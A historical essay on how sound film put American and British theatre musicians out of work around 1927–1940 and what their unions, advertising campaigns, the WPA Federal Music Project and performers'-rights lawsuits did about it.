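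In Washington, the first theatre installed sound in December 1927, almost three years before the contract of October 1930 brought the mass dismissals. The white cinemas' regular players who then lost their jobs had together earned $7,500 a week, so each extra month was worth up to $32,500 to them. Few of them owed the whole delay to the earlier contract, because most of the city's cinemas needed live music until they installed sound in 1929 or 1930. The delay also meant that these musicians had to look for other work during the Depression instead of during the boom of 1928.

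Leiter reports that some theatres ended contracts early by buying them from the union. An owner with 15 players and a year left on the contract would have saved money by paying anything less than the $46,800 he still owed in wages. A buyout could therefore give musicians cash for the months they would no longer work, but because the union was the seller, each musician's share depended on how the local divided the money.

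### Sharing the remaining work

In 1929 a committee of the New York local considered spreading the surviving jobs among more people through job-sharing, a ban on playing more than one instrument, and a three-hour daily limit on film work, after which the owner would have to bring in a second orchestra. The local also raised its joining fee to $100 and limited new members to 20 a month. Both members and officers were divided over sharing work, since those who still had jobs would have to give up some of it.

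The federal government revived the idea in 1933. Its National Recovery Administration drew up industry codes that set minimum wages and maximum hours, partly to spread employment. The codes did little for musicians, because few worked more than 40 hours a week. International Musician (1933), the AFM's journal, printed an official ruling that the minimum wage in the President's general agreement with employers applied to musicians, but the limit on hours did not apply to professionals.

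At the government's request, the union then tried rotating theatre jobs. Every fourth week, an unemployed musician took the place of a regular player, at no extra cost to the theatre. A regular who had earned $50 a week now averaged $37.50. Even if all 4,100 musicians still in theatres had taken part, the scheme would have freed the equivalent of 1,025 full-time jobs, about a tenth of the number lost between 1928 and 1931. It would have added nothing to musicians' total wages. Employers complained that substitutes disrupted a well-rehearsed orchestra, and regular players resented the lost pay. The union abandoned the national scheme in 1934 but let locals continue it.

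### The New York pickets and the sit-in

In the summer of 1936 the New York local tried to win back jobs that had been gone for years. Nearly 5,000 people came to a mass meeting at the Manhattan Opera House, where the local's secretary proposed a boycott of neighbourhood cinemas that had no musicians. The local printed 50,000 buttons and 10,000 shop-window placards, and its members picketed cinemas across the city. In a letter to the *New York Times*, it complained that owners had removed orchestras and actors to increase their profits, and denied that it was fighting recorded music.

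Neighbourhood committees also asked cinema managers for live music, but none of this produced jobs. The picket lines thinned over the winter, and other New York unions gave little help. In 1937 the local concentrated on the RKO chain, which ran 28 theatres in the city and had turned vaudeville houses into cinemas. Two hundred members staged a sit-in at the RKO Palace. That June the AFM's national convention refused to support the campaign and rejected the local's proposals for action against the film studios and a ban on recording. Strike pay and relief were draining the local's funds, and its board ended the campaign on 8 July. Leiter found that the campaign produced no permanent gains.

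### The radio quotas of 1937–40

The same convention told Weber to act against recorded music in radio. The union had more power there because the networks broadcast live bands every week and many of their programmes needed an orchestra, whereas a cinema with sound equipment could manage without live players. Petrillo had forced the union to confront the issue by announcing in December 1936 that Chicago's musicians would stop recording unless their local gave permission.

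Weber called in the broadcasters and the record companies. He set a date for a national radio strike in case the broadcasters stayed away, and also threatened to stop all recording. The union demanded that every station using records employ some union members, and that no station send a musical programme to a station that employed none. Well over half of all stations had no musicians and relied on records and network programmes. The broadcasters at first replied that it was the union's job to persuade the small stations to hire.

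After 14 weeks of negotiation, the three networks' main stations and the independently owned stations that carried their programmes agreed to spend an extra $2 million a year on staff musicians. They had been spending $3.5 million, so this was an increase of 57 per cent. Stations outside the networks accepted a formula in 1938:

annual spending on staff musicians = 5.5% × (1937 income from selling airtime − $15,000)

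Stations with an income of $20,000 or less were exempt, and the formula required little spending from the others. A station that had sold $50,000 of airtime had to spend $1,925 a year, or $37 a week, less than one theatre musician's wage. Orchestra leaders' salaries counted towards the required amount, which left less for the players.

The extra $2 million from the network stations was about 8 per cent of the annual wage loss of $26 million. At $50 a week, it would have paid for about 770 full-time jobs. The money came at least seven years after most of the theatre dismissals, and the stations had to hire union members, who did not have to be former theatre musicians. Those who had left music by then gained nothing unless they returned and a station hired them.

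The agreements lasted two years. The Department of Justice advised that they were illegal, and the parties did not renew them when they expired in 1940. The number of stations kept growing while the number of staff musicians fell.

As national president, Petrillo replaced the spending targets with a quota of musicians for each station. If a network affiliate refused, the union first stopped well-known bands from playing for the whole network, then withdrew the network's studio musicians from unsponsored programmes, and finally called a strike. Networks disliked losing music and sponsors because of one small affiliate, and Leiter found that the union won every such case it pursued seriously. KSTP in St. Paul, Minnesota, held out for 11 months from 1944 before accepting its quota. The union had less power over independent stations because they depended more on records.

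### Standby pay and the Lea Act

Petrillo had also developed the standby, a musician paid to be present but not to play. The union usually asked for standbys when someone hired amateurs, non-union players or musicians from another city. Sometimes the employer paid the union a fee and nobody came. Major Edward Bowes, who put amateur performers on the radio, paid an average of $150 a week in this way.

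The standby system was easy to ridicule. Time's *Carry Your Piccolo* reported that the New York teamsters had asked the musicians' local to make well-known bands hire teamsters to carry their instruments into theatres, at $10 a man by day and $20 by night. It presented this request as just as reasonable as the standby system.

Petrillo's treatment of student musicians caused more serious trouble. In 1942 he made the NBC network cancel concerts by a youth orchestra from a music camp at Interlochen, Michigan, arguing that amateurs took airtime from professionals. The camp's representatives said NBC filled the time with its own studio orchestra and hired no additional musicians, so the ban brought professionals little or no extra work. It also angered many members of Congress.

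In April 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed or to pay for work that nobody did. Petrillo tested it at WAAF, a Chicago station with three musicians, by demanding three more and calling a strike when the station refused. Government lawyers told the court that a switchboard operator and another office worker had done the three strikers' work ever since. A district judge found the Act unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to three in June 1947. The judge then acquitted Petrillo for lack of proof that he had tried to force the station to hire unnecessary musicians. The union nevertheless stopped collecting standby fees from radio, and stations cut their staff musicians substantially in the following years.

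Critics were right that some of these rules paid for unneeded work. In St. Louis, for example, players received a full week's wage for ninety seconds a show. But the rules could also ease the change without preventing it, at least in large theatres. *Labor Troubles* judges the cost of the St. Louis concessions minimal beside what the owners saved through mass dismissals. An owner who had to keep seven of 15 players at $60 a week would still save $480 a week. That would pay for $15,000 of equipment in 31 weeks, compared with 17 if he could dismiss all 15. The defence is much weaker for a small cinema with one organist, where Chicago's demand for six players would have made sound far more expensive than the silent films it replaced.

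Minimum orchestras and quotas also paid musicians who kept or found jobs. The dismissal payment that Miller would not discuss was better targeted, because it would have gone to musicians who lost theirs. At $2 per day of service, a musician who had worked 300 days would have received $600, or 12 weeks' wages at $50 a week. If theatres had paid that much to everyone who lost one of the 9,885 jobs, the total would have been about $5.9 million, nearly three times what the network stations' quota added in a year. Each owner would have recovered the cost from the first 12 weeks of wages he no longer paid.

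## The advertising campaign against canned music

While the locals bargained over the size of orchestras, the national union tried to change what audiences wanted. From October 1929 until the end of 1931 it bought newspaper advertisements against "canned music", its name for recorded music used in place of live players. More than three million people signed coupons in support, but theatres went on dismissing musicians.

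### Why Weber chose persuasion

Weber (1931) told delegates in *President Weber's Annual Report* that refusing to record would have exposed the union to ridicule for telling theatregoers they could hear only what musicians approved. There were two other reasons not to refuse: resisting a new technology was futile, and the studios might hire players away from the union. Weber admitted he had believed for a time that a refusal might work.

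He also ruled out a public boycott, which he thought would only advertise the talkies. He believed that people who lost work to a machine could not win it back by asking for sympathy, so the union had to convince audiences that they were losing something too. This made some sense, since theatre owners with sound equipment no longer needed musicians but still needed customers.

The union first tried to put its case on the radio. That failed, Weber wrote, partly because the companies that controlled radio had ties to the film business and partly because they did not want to help a union. The union then bought newspaper advertisements with money from the 2 per cent tax on theatre musicians' wages, which also financed strike pay. Only members who still had theatre jobs therefore paid for the campaign. Theatre musicians' wages totalled about $700,000 a week in 1930, so the tax raised about $14,000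 a week. The campaign eventually cost nearly $1 million, or about 71 weeks of receipts at that rate.

### The robot and the coupon

The first advertisement appeared on 21 October 1929, according to *A Robot Has No Soul*, a Black Gate article by a historian of robots in popular culture. It ran in about 600 newspapers and, according to Time, showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept above it and a dog howled beside it.

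In the text, the union argued that the quality of music depends on the player's mood and on contact with the audience, so a machine loses what matters most. *Mrs. Winter Denies She Said Stupidity Supplants Immorality in Pictures* (1929), a page of trade news in Exhibitors Herald-World, included the film industry's reply that a musician in a studio also has moods and that the recording carries them to the audience. The industry also argued that sound films were bringing good music to people who had rarely heard any, and that some of them would start going to concerts.

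The union had a better argument about synchronisation. It pointed out that matching music to a film does not improve the music, and that theatres could have played amplified records all along. It said owners were using the public's excitement about hearing actors talk to get rid of orchestras. This was a fair complaint about silent films with a recorded score, but less so about films that mixed speech and music on one soundtrack, because an orchestra could not easily play along with them.

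Early in 1930 the union added to its advertisements a coupon that readers could sign and return to join a Music Defense League. Members neither paid nor promised anything. Weber reported in *Amazing Demand for Real Music* (1930) that 900 newspapers and 15 magazines were carrying the coupon and that music stores had received 3,000 ballot boxes. Leiter counts 798 newspapers and 24 magazines in the campaign. The union threw out duplicates and filed the coupons by city so that it could show local theatre managers how many of their customers wanted live music.

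Smithsonian Magazine reprints the text of a coupon advertisement from the Syracuse Herald of 2 September 1930. Its argument has four steps:

1. The robot cannot make music, but it can stop the people who do.
2. It is crowding living music out of the theatre.
3. Only the theatre-going public can prevent this.
4. Every lover of music should therefore sign the coupon and join in "this rescue of Art from debasement".

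The text does not mention wages or unemployment. It presents art and the reader's own evening out as the victims, as Weber's strategy required. The fourth step is the weak point, because a reader could agree with the whole text, post the coupon and still go to a talkie the same night. The union did not ask readers to avoid cinemas without musicians or to pay more at cinemas that had them.

Another advertisement, from June 1930, did mention jobs, but only to make a point about culture. It asked whether the 300 musicians who recorded in Hollywood were too few to sustain artistic progress. This was a stronger argument than the one about mood, because it did not depend on whether listeners could hear anything wrong with a recording. Theatres had given thousands of players steady work, and without that prospect fewer people would spend years learning an instrument.

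Walter Damrosch, a well-known conductor who worked for NBC radio, told the union to give up. He compared its campaign to the hand weavers' resistance to machinery, and predicted that recorded and broadcast music would create enough interest for smaller cities to form symphony orchestras. Weber answered that symphony orchestras had always depended on rich donors. He added that if canned music was as good as Damrosch believed, it would satisfy the new demand by itself. Mauri's later study of radio found gains for musicians in some places and losses in others, which partly supports both men.

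### How much support the coupons showed

The League gained 1,785,229 members in its first sixty days, according to a union advertisement quoted by Black Gate. International Musician (1930) put the total at more than two million by that summer's convention, and Leiter gives a final figure of more than three million. Up to three-fifths of the members therefore joined in the first two months, although the advertisements ran for nearly two more years.

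Weber called the response spontaneous and estimated that ten other people agreed with each person who signed. But in the same issue he told every union member to collect signatures from music lovers they knew. The union had about 140,000 members, so about 21 signatures from each would have produced all three million. These accounts don't record how many coupons came from strangers reading a newspaper and how many came from members' friends and relatives.

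Many newspapers published editorials supporting the union. Leiter thinks the union's spending on advertising partly explains this support, so the editorials are poor evidence of what the public thought. Some editors disagreed with the union anyway. The Capital Times of Madison, Wisconsin, ran one of the robot advertisements in September 1930, and three weeks later it told readers that the robot's music was as acceptable as that of most local orchestras.

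The evidence from audiences is slight. A New York newspaper interviewed six people in the street, and five said they would like cinema orchestras back. A columnist in Printers' Ink, an advertising trade magazine, reported that the robot advertisements were making some cinema-goers care whether their music came from an orchestra or a phonograph, which they had never done before, though he also mentioned that they went to the movies often.

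### Whether the campaign saved any jobs

Executives from two large theatre chains, Paramount Publix and RKO, told the union's 1930 convention to expect decidedly more theatre work in the coming season. Instead, theatres cut about 4,000 more jobs. A member in Toledo, Ohio, wrote in 1931 that the campaign might be getting results somewhere, but he could see none in his city, which had 300,000 people and 19 working theatre musicians.

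Leiter nevertheless judges that the League's main achievement was perhaps to slow the loss of theatre jobs, though he calls its success quite limited. He offers no evidence that it slowed the loss at all. The tax records allow a rough check:

| Change between fiscal years | Jobs lost | Share of the earlier year's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 to 1929–30 | 5,920 | 29.9% |
| 1929–30 to 1930–31 | 4,065 | 29.3% |

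Fewer jobs disappeared in the second period, when the campaign was fully under way, but fewer were left to lose, so the rate of loss hardly changed. This does not prove that the advertisements failed, because larger effects could have hidden a small one. The worsening Depression should have sped up the dismissals, while most of the biggest theatres had already installed sound, which should have slowed them.

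Even a small effect would have justified the expense. At $50 a week, $1 million would pay for about 190 jobs for two years, fewer than 2 per cent of those lost between 1928 and 1931. If the advertisements persuaded theatres to keep that many players for two years who would otherwise have lost their jobs, the musicians got their money back in wages. The surviving figures are too coarse to detect a difference of 190 jobs, so Leiter's judgement could be right, but nothing in the record supports it.

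Weber made a different claim, that the campaign had protected the wages of those who still had work. In 1930 the five leading theatre chains demanded lower pay, longer hours and free overtime. He wrote to their presidents that musicians would leave the theatres rather than accept. Within days the chains withdrew the demands on pay and hours, but they kept their freedom to bargain for smaller orchestras. In his report, Weber said the advertisements had helped by showing employers that the union was still powerful. He also credited the strike fund, which then held about $800,000 and made his threat of a national strike believable. The strike fund is the more convincing explanation, and the advertising also drew money from it.

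Weber also credited the campaign with turning the public against filmed musicals. Studios had cut their production of canned music, in some cases by 75 per cent, and songwriters and musical directors were leaving Hollywood. But audiences may have just tired of musicals, and Weber himself thought the novelty of the talkies had worn off. The decline in musicals did not help theatre musicians, because cinemas could show films with more talk and less music, which needed no orchestra either. Recording musicians, who were also union members, presumably lost work.

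### What the campaign cost

The $500,000 that most modern accounts give as the campaign's cost was its initial budget. Time reported in October 1929 that the union would spend up to that amount. The union then extended the campaign. International Musician's *The Chattanooga Convention* (1931) records that delegates at that year's convention debated ending the advertisements and the tax that paid for them, but kept both. The executive board could continue the advertising for another year at its discretion. Leiter puts the total at nearly $1 million over two years, and Black Gate estimates $1.1 million by the end of 1931. These figures are consistent if the union spent about $500,000 a year.

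The campaign's $1 million went to newspapers, magazines and a publicity firm. Divided among the nearly 10,000 jobs lost between 1928 and 1931, it would have come to about $100 each, or two weeks' pay. That would not have supported anyone for long, but a musician who had just lost a job would have gained more from it than from an advertisement.

### Signatures and ticket sales

During the Depression the union also encouraged its locals to hold a Living Music Day. A local newspaper would print a special supplement in which shopkeepers advertised the concerts they were sponsoring in their stores. The union local supplied the bands free of charge, and the musicians hoped that paid work would follow. More than 120 cities took part, and someone organised a Living Music Day in Johannesburg. Leiter found that it led to a few occasional jobs at events such as fashion shows, and that very few locals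 repeated it.

The coupons had the same weakness as a measure of demand, since signing one cost at most a stamp. Cinema attendance reached about 90 million a week in 1930, and many League members probably attended. Replacing the musicians' annual wage loss of $26 million would have cost three million signers about 17 cents a week each. Nobody asked them to pay this, so the coupons cannot show how many would have done so. Surveys that ask people whether they prefer human-made work to AI-made work have the same limitation, unless respondents also have to choose between the two at a price.

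Ticket sales are imperfect evidence too. A film critic in Cincinnati complained to Weber that theatres had replaced real music without finding out whether anyone wanted the change, and that customers had to accept it or stay away. He was right that most customers never got to choose between the same talking picture with and without a live orchestra. They chose between going to the talkies and staying at home. Those who went wanted sound films more than they minded losing the orchestra, but they may still have missed it.

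Some audiences did pay for live musicians, in theatres that put on a stage show as well as a film. By 1931 RKO was pressing for the return of vaudeville, and Fox had set up a circuit of forty theatres for touring shows. The number of working theatre musicians in New York had fallen from 3,100 to about 1,100, but rose to 1,500 over the winter of 1930–31. Weber took the chains' renewed interest in live acts as a sign that the public was tiring of canned entertainment. As in Washington, however, the musicians accompanied live acts, which audiences came to watch as well as hear.

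## Government jobs for unemployed musicians

The AFM used strikes and advertisements to protect theatre jobs, but its locals also had to help members who had already lost theirs. The Depression made this harder, because more members asked for help just as fewer could pay their dues.

### What the locals could afford

Petrillo's Chicago local used union funds to pay unemployed members to play in the parks and charitable institutions of Cook County. It also gave them hundreds of baskets of goods a week, according to Leiter. In 1933, looking for someone else to pay them, Petrillo decided that the Chicago Park District should hire his members to play free concerts. He pressed local politicians and got himself appointed to the district's board. Chicago Classical Review's *Celebrating its 75th, Grant Park Music Festival to look back and forward* recounts that the district agreed in 1935 to pay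 for a nine-week season in Grant Park. The festival that grew out of these concerts was still running 75 years later.

The New York local did much less. It set up a relief fund of $10,000 in November 1930 and later gave all members more time to pay their dues. The fund amounted to 59 cents for each of the local's roughly 17,000 members, or about $6 for each of the 1,700 theatre jobs the city lost between 1928 and 1931. Jacob Goldberg (2008) calls these token measures in *Swingin' the Color Line*, a history of the local's Black members. Alice Jackson, who had lost her job at a Harlem theatre in 1929, was among those who asked the local for help. She told its board that Harlem theatres were hiring boys at $12 to $15 a week to run music machines.

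The national union was in no position to make up the difference, since its general fund ran a deficit in both 1932 and 1933.

### The Federal Music Project

By March 1934 the Civil Works Administration, a short-lived federal jobs agency, was paying the members of several dozen orchestras and bands to give free concerts. New Deal Accomplishments (2025), a blog that collects official reports from the period, also records that the next agency supported five symphony orchestras and 16 smaller groups in New York state. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration (WPA) took over federal work relief, and that September it approved a national programme for unemployed artists, writers, actors and musicians. The music part became the Federal Music Project, directed by Nikolai Sokoloff, who had been the first conductor of the Cleveland Orchestra.

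The project mainly hired professional musicians on the relief rolls, the local lists of people who qualified for public assistance. The Library of Congress's *The U. S. Work Projects Administration Federal Music Project* (1999) records that the project also aimed to retrain musicians and help them support themselves again. Officials graded applicants by professional ability and assigned them to suitable groups. According to the *Final Report on the WPA Program*, many projects then gave their workers further training.

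Officials had to decide who counted as a professional musician. Albert Goldberg (1982), who had directed the project in Illinois, recalled in an interview that Petrillo wanted it to hire only union members. Goldberg thought this was ridiculous because the project was for all citizens and nobody should have had to pay a union to get a public job. Officials eventually required applicants to have earned a certain percentage of their income from music. This rule was hard to apply in small towns, where people on relief had often earned part of their living by playing at Saturday dances. Goldberg's first task was to start a band in Oak Park, a Chicago suburb. He spent almost a month finding musicians who seemed eligible, but none came to the first rehearsal.

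In Chicago, ordinary players earned $94 a month and supervisors, including conductors, earned $150. WPA construction workers earned $65. In New York, the union local bargained over how many "services" (rehearsals and performances) players owed for their pay. One of its officers boasted in 1939 that its members had the highest pay and the fewest services of any in the project.

By 1938 the project had 40 symphony orchestras, about 80 smaller concert orchestras, 69 bands, 52 dance orchestras and 30 opera and choral units. They gave more than 4,500 performances a month, with an average audience of about 690. These figures come from the WPA's 1938 report on its own work, reprinted in GG Archives' *The WPA Federal Music Project*. The project employed as many as 1,600 music teachers, whose classes had a monthly attendance of more than 140,000. It also hired people to copy scores and parts by hand.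 Terry (2010), in *For the People*, explains that the WPA could have bought printed music but chose copying because it employed more people.

The project also made recordings. WNYC (2011), a New York radio station, reports that the WPA sent thousands of discs to hundreds of stations, partly to reach places that had no project orchestra. The government supplied broadcasters with recorded music in the same years that the AFM demanded that stations using records hire live players.

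### How many theatre musicians the project reached

Estimates of the project's peak size differ slightly. Leiter counts 14,800 people, of whom 12,300 were AFM members and 2,500 were non-union musicians and music teachers. The WPA's 1938 report gives a peak of nearly 16,000 and says the number had since fallen to about 10,000. Time's *Relief Melodies*, an early account of the project, reported that 15,639 people had moved to it from other relief jobs. That total included singers, composers, librarians, piano tuners and music binders, which may explain why it is higher than Leiter's.

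On any of these counts, the project had more places at its peak than the 9,885 theatre jobs lost between 1928 and 1931. Union members alone filled about a quarter more places than that. But theatre musicians had to compete for places with everyone else the Depression had put out of work, so the project was far less useful to them than it looks from these totals.

Rutgers University Libraries put unemployment among American musicians at about 70 per cent between 1929 and 1934. If that rate applied to the AFM's 101,111 members in 1934, about 71,000 of them were out of work, and the theatre jobs lost by 1931 equalled about 14 per cent of that number. If former theatre players had received the same share of the 12,300 government jobs, they would have filled about 1,700. The unemployment figure may be too high, since many members had another occupation, but halving it would raise the estimate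 only to about 3,400.

Theatres in Chicago had cut nearly 1,900 musicians by the mid-1930s. Chronicling Illinois' *Federal Music Project Collection* says that the project employed more than 400 people there. Even if all of them had come from theatres, that would have made up for only about a fifth of the lost jobs, and many had come from elsewhere. The Illinois Symphony Orchestra, the project's best-known group in the state, was built around players from the bankrupt Chicago Opera.

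The relief test also excluded displaced musicians who had found another way to support themselves. The Washington organist who had moved to a clothing store, for example, was probably not poor enough to qualify, and a man living on his savings might have had to spend them first. This was reasonable for a programme meant to relieve poverty, and officials did not have to decide whether each applicant had lost his or her job because of sound or the Depression. But it meant the project did not compensate people for being displaced.

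The Federal Music Project also came late. Washington players dismissed in October 1930 waited five years for it, and New York players dismissed in 1928 waited seven. A musician who had earned $50 a week lost $13,000 in wages over five years without work, and the project made up none of it. It paid $94 a month, which is less than $22 a week, or 43 per cent of the old theatre wage. Prices had fallen since 1929, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

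If the project had given a place to one musician for each lost theatre job, their pay at the Chicago rate would have been:

9,885 × $94 × 12 = $11.2 million a year.

That is 43 per cent of the annual wage loss of $26 million. With 1,700 to 3,400 former theatre players, the total falls to $1.9 million to $3.8 million, or about 7 to 15 per cent of the loss. Both estimates are probably too high for most years, because they are based on Chicago earnings for all players and on the project's peak size.

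Jacob Goldberg puts total spending at more than $50 million from 1935 to 1940, or roughly $10 million a year. Much of this presumably went to musicians as wages. The WPA's theatre programme, which also employed some musicians, spent nine-tenths of its money on wages, according to GG Archives' *The WPA Federal Theatre Project*.

Nobody appears to have counted the former theatre players in the project. Leiter gives no number, and neither do the WPA's 1938 and final reports. The closest thing to evidence is a remark in the final report that the AFM took a special interest in the project's orchestras because they employed many of its older members. Some of those members must have played in theatres.

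The project may have been particularly valuable to Black musicians, many of whom were outside the union. Applicants did not have to be members, and LAist (2020) reports that Black and white artists earned the same wages, whereas Black and white organists in Washington's cinemas did not. But local officials did not always follow the project's stated policy. Terry found that the Memphis band appeared entirely white in photographs.

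### The arguments over relief work and pay

The AFM supported cash relief, but when the government required people to work for it, the union wanted musicians to work as musicians. Some of the officials in charge did not think playing music should count as relief work, and Leiter writes that musicians often had to take unrelated jobs.

The WPA's 1938 report argued that artists were among the most expensively trained people in the country and that other work would destroy their skills. Keeping those skills also gave musicians their best chance of returning to private employment. According to Time, Sokoloff reported that hundreds of musicians had arrived from outdoor relief jobs with swollen, calloused fingers and chapped lips. A violinist or trumpeter in that condition could not play properly, so digging ditches could make it harder to get off relief. Harry Hopkins, who ran the WPA, answered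 people who doubted that artists deserved federal jobs by saying "they've got to eat just like other people!", as Atencio quotes him in a study of the theatre programme.

Critics regarded the arts programmes as a waste of public money. The Chicago Tribune ridiculed the music project, as it did everything else the WPA tried. The Los Angeles newspapers also opposed public spending on the arts, but the historian Peter Gough, quoted in LAist, found that several of their articles made an exception for music. A more practical worry was that subsidised orchestras would take audiences from private ones. In Chicago, Albert Goldberg tried to avoid this by playing American works and pieces that the Chicago Symphony neglected. The argument that musicians had to keep up their skills was stronger for those who could expect to return to music than for cinema organists, whose jobs had almost disappeared.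 The organists might have gained more from retraining as teachers, which the project also offered to some musicians.

The dispute over pay was partly about musicians outside the project. The AFM had opposed the government's industry codes in 1933 because it feared that any official minimum wage below union rates would encourage employers to cut pay. A low relief wage carried the same risk, and the union fought every attempt to reduce musicians' relief pay. One objection was that the musicians already earned 45 per cent more than construction workers on relief. With a fixed budget, higher pay also meant fewer jobs. The money that paid 10,000 people $94 a month could have paid about 14,500 people $65.

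Union pressure could also divert relief money to favoured individuals. Albert Goldberg had appointed a former Chicago Symphony violinist to conduct concerts in schools, without knowing that the man was a friend of Petrillo's. When the violinist proved unable to conduct, Petrillo refused to let his replacement work in Chicago. They settled the matter in Petrillo's office, where Goldberg could see a gun in the open desk drawer. The replacement got the job, and the violinist copied music instead but kept his supervisor's salary of $150 a month, against the project's rules. But the union also helped the project by sometimes paying for a player when an orchestra needed an instrument that nobody on the relief rolls could play.

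The AFM also opposed cuts in relief spending, arguing that the country needed more relief work. In 1939, however, Congress stopped funding projects that the WPA sponsored alone, partly because local governments contributed nothing to them. Members of Congress also alleged that Communists dominated the arts programmes in New York. The theatre programme closed, but the music project continued in most states under state sponsors.

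*The Federal Music Project* (Taylor, 2023) also found that music had attracted less criticism than the other arts. Albert Goldberg thought this was because politicians knew little about music and could not tell whether a symphony was preaching communism. He remembered Everett Dirksen, then a junior congressman from Illinois, complaining that the project did not play enough marches.

### What happened to the musicians afterwards

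The WPA's 1938 report gives examples of musicians who found private jobs. The Boston Symphony hired eight and the Pittsburgh Symphony twelve, and all but one of the country's subscription orchestras had taken at least one. Several small groups had found private work together, and many teachers had joined the regular staff of schools. But the report gives no total, so it doesn't show how much of the project's drop in employment, about 6,000 from its peak, came from people leaving for other jobs. The WPA was also reporting on its own success, so it had reason to choose encouraging examples.

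The state programmes lasted until 1943. WPA officials had hoped that many cities would take over their orchestras, but few did, which the final report attributes to the war. Of the 22 principal symphony orchestras it lists, three became permanent, in Buffalo, Oklahoma and Utah. Albert Goldberg remembered only the one in Oklahoma and thought that the project had produced "no lasting results". He said that the project's Sunday concerts in Chicago, with tickets at 25 and 50 cents, usually filled the theatre but would have lost an enormous amount of money if the government had not paid the musicians.

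## Performers' legal rights in recordings: the American defeat and the British alternative

Relief jobs lasted only as long as governments paid for them. Some musicians wanted an income that did not depend on public money or an employer's goodwill, so they sought a performer's right, a legal right to control, or be paid for, the use of recordings on which they had played. Radio made the question urgent. According to testimony in *Waring v. WDAS Broadcasting Station, Inc* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1937), the first American case on the subject, 350 to 450 stations used records almost exclusively in place of live players. The stations paid composers and publishers for the songs but owed nothing to the musicians on the records.

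### Why composers could collect

Composers owed their advantage to the Copyright Act of 1909. Before then, American courts had held that piano rolls and records fell outside copyright. Under the Act, a composer controlled the first recording of a song, and anyone else could then record it for two cents a copy. Composers could also charge for public performances given for profit, which came to include broadcasts. They and their publishers assigned the performance right to the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, which licensed stations to broadcast the music.

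Congress created no copyright in the record itself. In 1935 the bandleader Fred Waring tried to register his "personal interpretation" of the song "Lullaby of Broadway", and the Register of Copyrights refused because nobody could write it down in musical notation. The record company Victor had paid Waring's orchestra $250 for each of the recordings in the Pennsylvania case. At two cents a copy, the owners of a song would have earned the same amount after 12,500 sales and received more for each further copy sold.

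In the same year Waring, Bing Crosby and other stars founded the National Association of Performing Artists with the Philadelphia lawyer Maurice Speiser. Mostly IP History's *Fred Waring and the Pennsylvanian Litigation* recounts that they divided the test cases by region. Waring sued in Pennsylvania and Paul Whiteman in New York, while two other bandleaders obtained consent decrees in California. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1936) reported that the broadcasters' association was telling stations that Waring's first victory, in a Philadelphia court, had no effect outside Pennsylvania.

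### Waring's victory

Waring's records carried the words "Not licensed for radio broadcast". The Philadelphia station WDAS bought one for 75 cents and broadcast it anyway. The Ford Motor Company was then paying his orchestra $13,500 for each weekly radio performance. Waring asked the court to stop the station, not to award him a royalty, because free repetition of his records was lowering the price of his live broadcasts.

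The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld an order against the radio station WDAS. It reasoned that a written composition is incomplete until someone plays it, so a performer who adds something new and artistic helps create the result and can own that contribution. Selling a record did not necessarily give up this ownership, because the label on the disc reserved only broadcasting and left buyers free to play it at home. The court also considered the restriction enforceable, since a station could hardly broadcast a record in secret. It found that WDAS was competing unfairly by selling advertisers the orchestra's own music at almost no cost to itself.

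Few musicians could have used this ruling. It covered only performers "who elevate interpretations to the realm of independent works of art", and the judges treated Ford's fee as striking proof that Waring qualified. A cinema organist on $40 a week had no such proof. The 25 or so members of Waring's orchestra also gained nothing they could enforce, because the court held that the right belonged to the company that ran the band. Waring owned 98 of that company's 100 shares.

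### Whiteman's defeat

The New York case began when Whiteman sued the company that owned the radio station WNEW. His record company, RCA, joined the suit and claimed any rights in the records for itself. In *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1939), the federal district court in New York considered three contracts covering nine recordings. In 1924 Whiteman had signed over all rights in his performances, on behalf of himself and "each and all of the members" of his orchestra. A verbal agreement in 1931 gave him a royalty but otherwise kept the old terms. He kept the right to sell records for broadcasting only in the third contract, of 1934, which covered only two of the nine recordings.

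RCA also argued that its engineers had contributed artistically by placing the musicians and balancing the sound. The judge accepted that this work was necessary but decided that "the performance was Whiteman's". He ordered WNEW to stop broadcasting the records, mainly because he found that the broadcasts competed unfairly with both Whiteman and RCA.

A year later, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reversed him in *RCA Mfg. Co. v. Whiteman* (1940). Judge Learned Hand, writing for the court, assumed for the sake of argument that a bandleader could own a performance, but held that this ownership ended when Whiteman and RCA sold the records to the public. Copyright is a power to prevent copying, and the station had played the records without copying them.

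Hand rejected the label's claim for a related reason. Once the right in the performance had ended, anyone who heard the record could copy it and broadcast the copy, so it made no sense to forbid the disc's buyer from broadcasting it. If labels could preserve the right, performers would have a monopoly that never expired, whereas Congress granted authors one only for a limited time. Any remedy had to come from a new statute, which Hand guessed Congress would refuse to pass. He added that he could not know whether conductors earned too little from records to keep making them.

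The two courts now openly disagreed. Hand accepted that the broadcasts were unlawful in Pennsylvania, but he could not keep them out of the state without also stopping the station from airing them everywhere else. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 1940.

Hand's objection about perpetual monopoly is serious, but a statute granting rights for a fixed term would have answered it. Without such a statute, the AFM had no property to license. A station that bought a record could play it without the musicians' permission and owed them nothing, so the union could not bargain over licences to broadcast. The union could still refuse to record, as it did in the ban of 1942–44.

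The defeat probably did the theatre musicians very little harm. If Whiteman had won, the right in a film soundtrack would have belonged to the few hundred people who played on it, or to whoever led or employed them. The studios could have made the owners sign it away, as Victor had done with Whiteman's whole orchestra in 1924. The organist whom the soundtrack replaced would have had no claim under either court's reasoning.

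### Cinema musicians in Britain

British cinemas dismissed their musicians slightly later than American ones and at least as thoroughly. Izod's *Screen Tests* gives figures that a Glasgow official of the Musicians' Union recorded for Scotland. In September 1929, 14 Scottish cinemas had sound and 70 musicians were out of work. A year later only 27 cinemas still lacked sound, and between 480 and 500 musicians had no job. By January 1931 about two dozen musicians still had cinema jobs, in at most ten cinemas, all in the countryside and the Borders.

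The union had little power to prevent this. During the 1920s it had mostly defended its members against other musicians, by opposing foreign players and free concerts by police and military bands. When a Black American band came to a London theatre in 1926, the union and the Ministry of Labour arranged for the theatre to employ an equal number of British musicians, who did not have to play. This was the same device as Petrillo's standby. Izod finds an openly racist agenda behind some of the union's campaigning. These tactics were useless against recorded soundtracks, and the union was weak in the cinemas even before sound arrived. It had won a legal ruling that managers could not impose a seven-day week, but after the General Strike of 1926 many managers ignored the ruling, confident that enough players would accept their terms.

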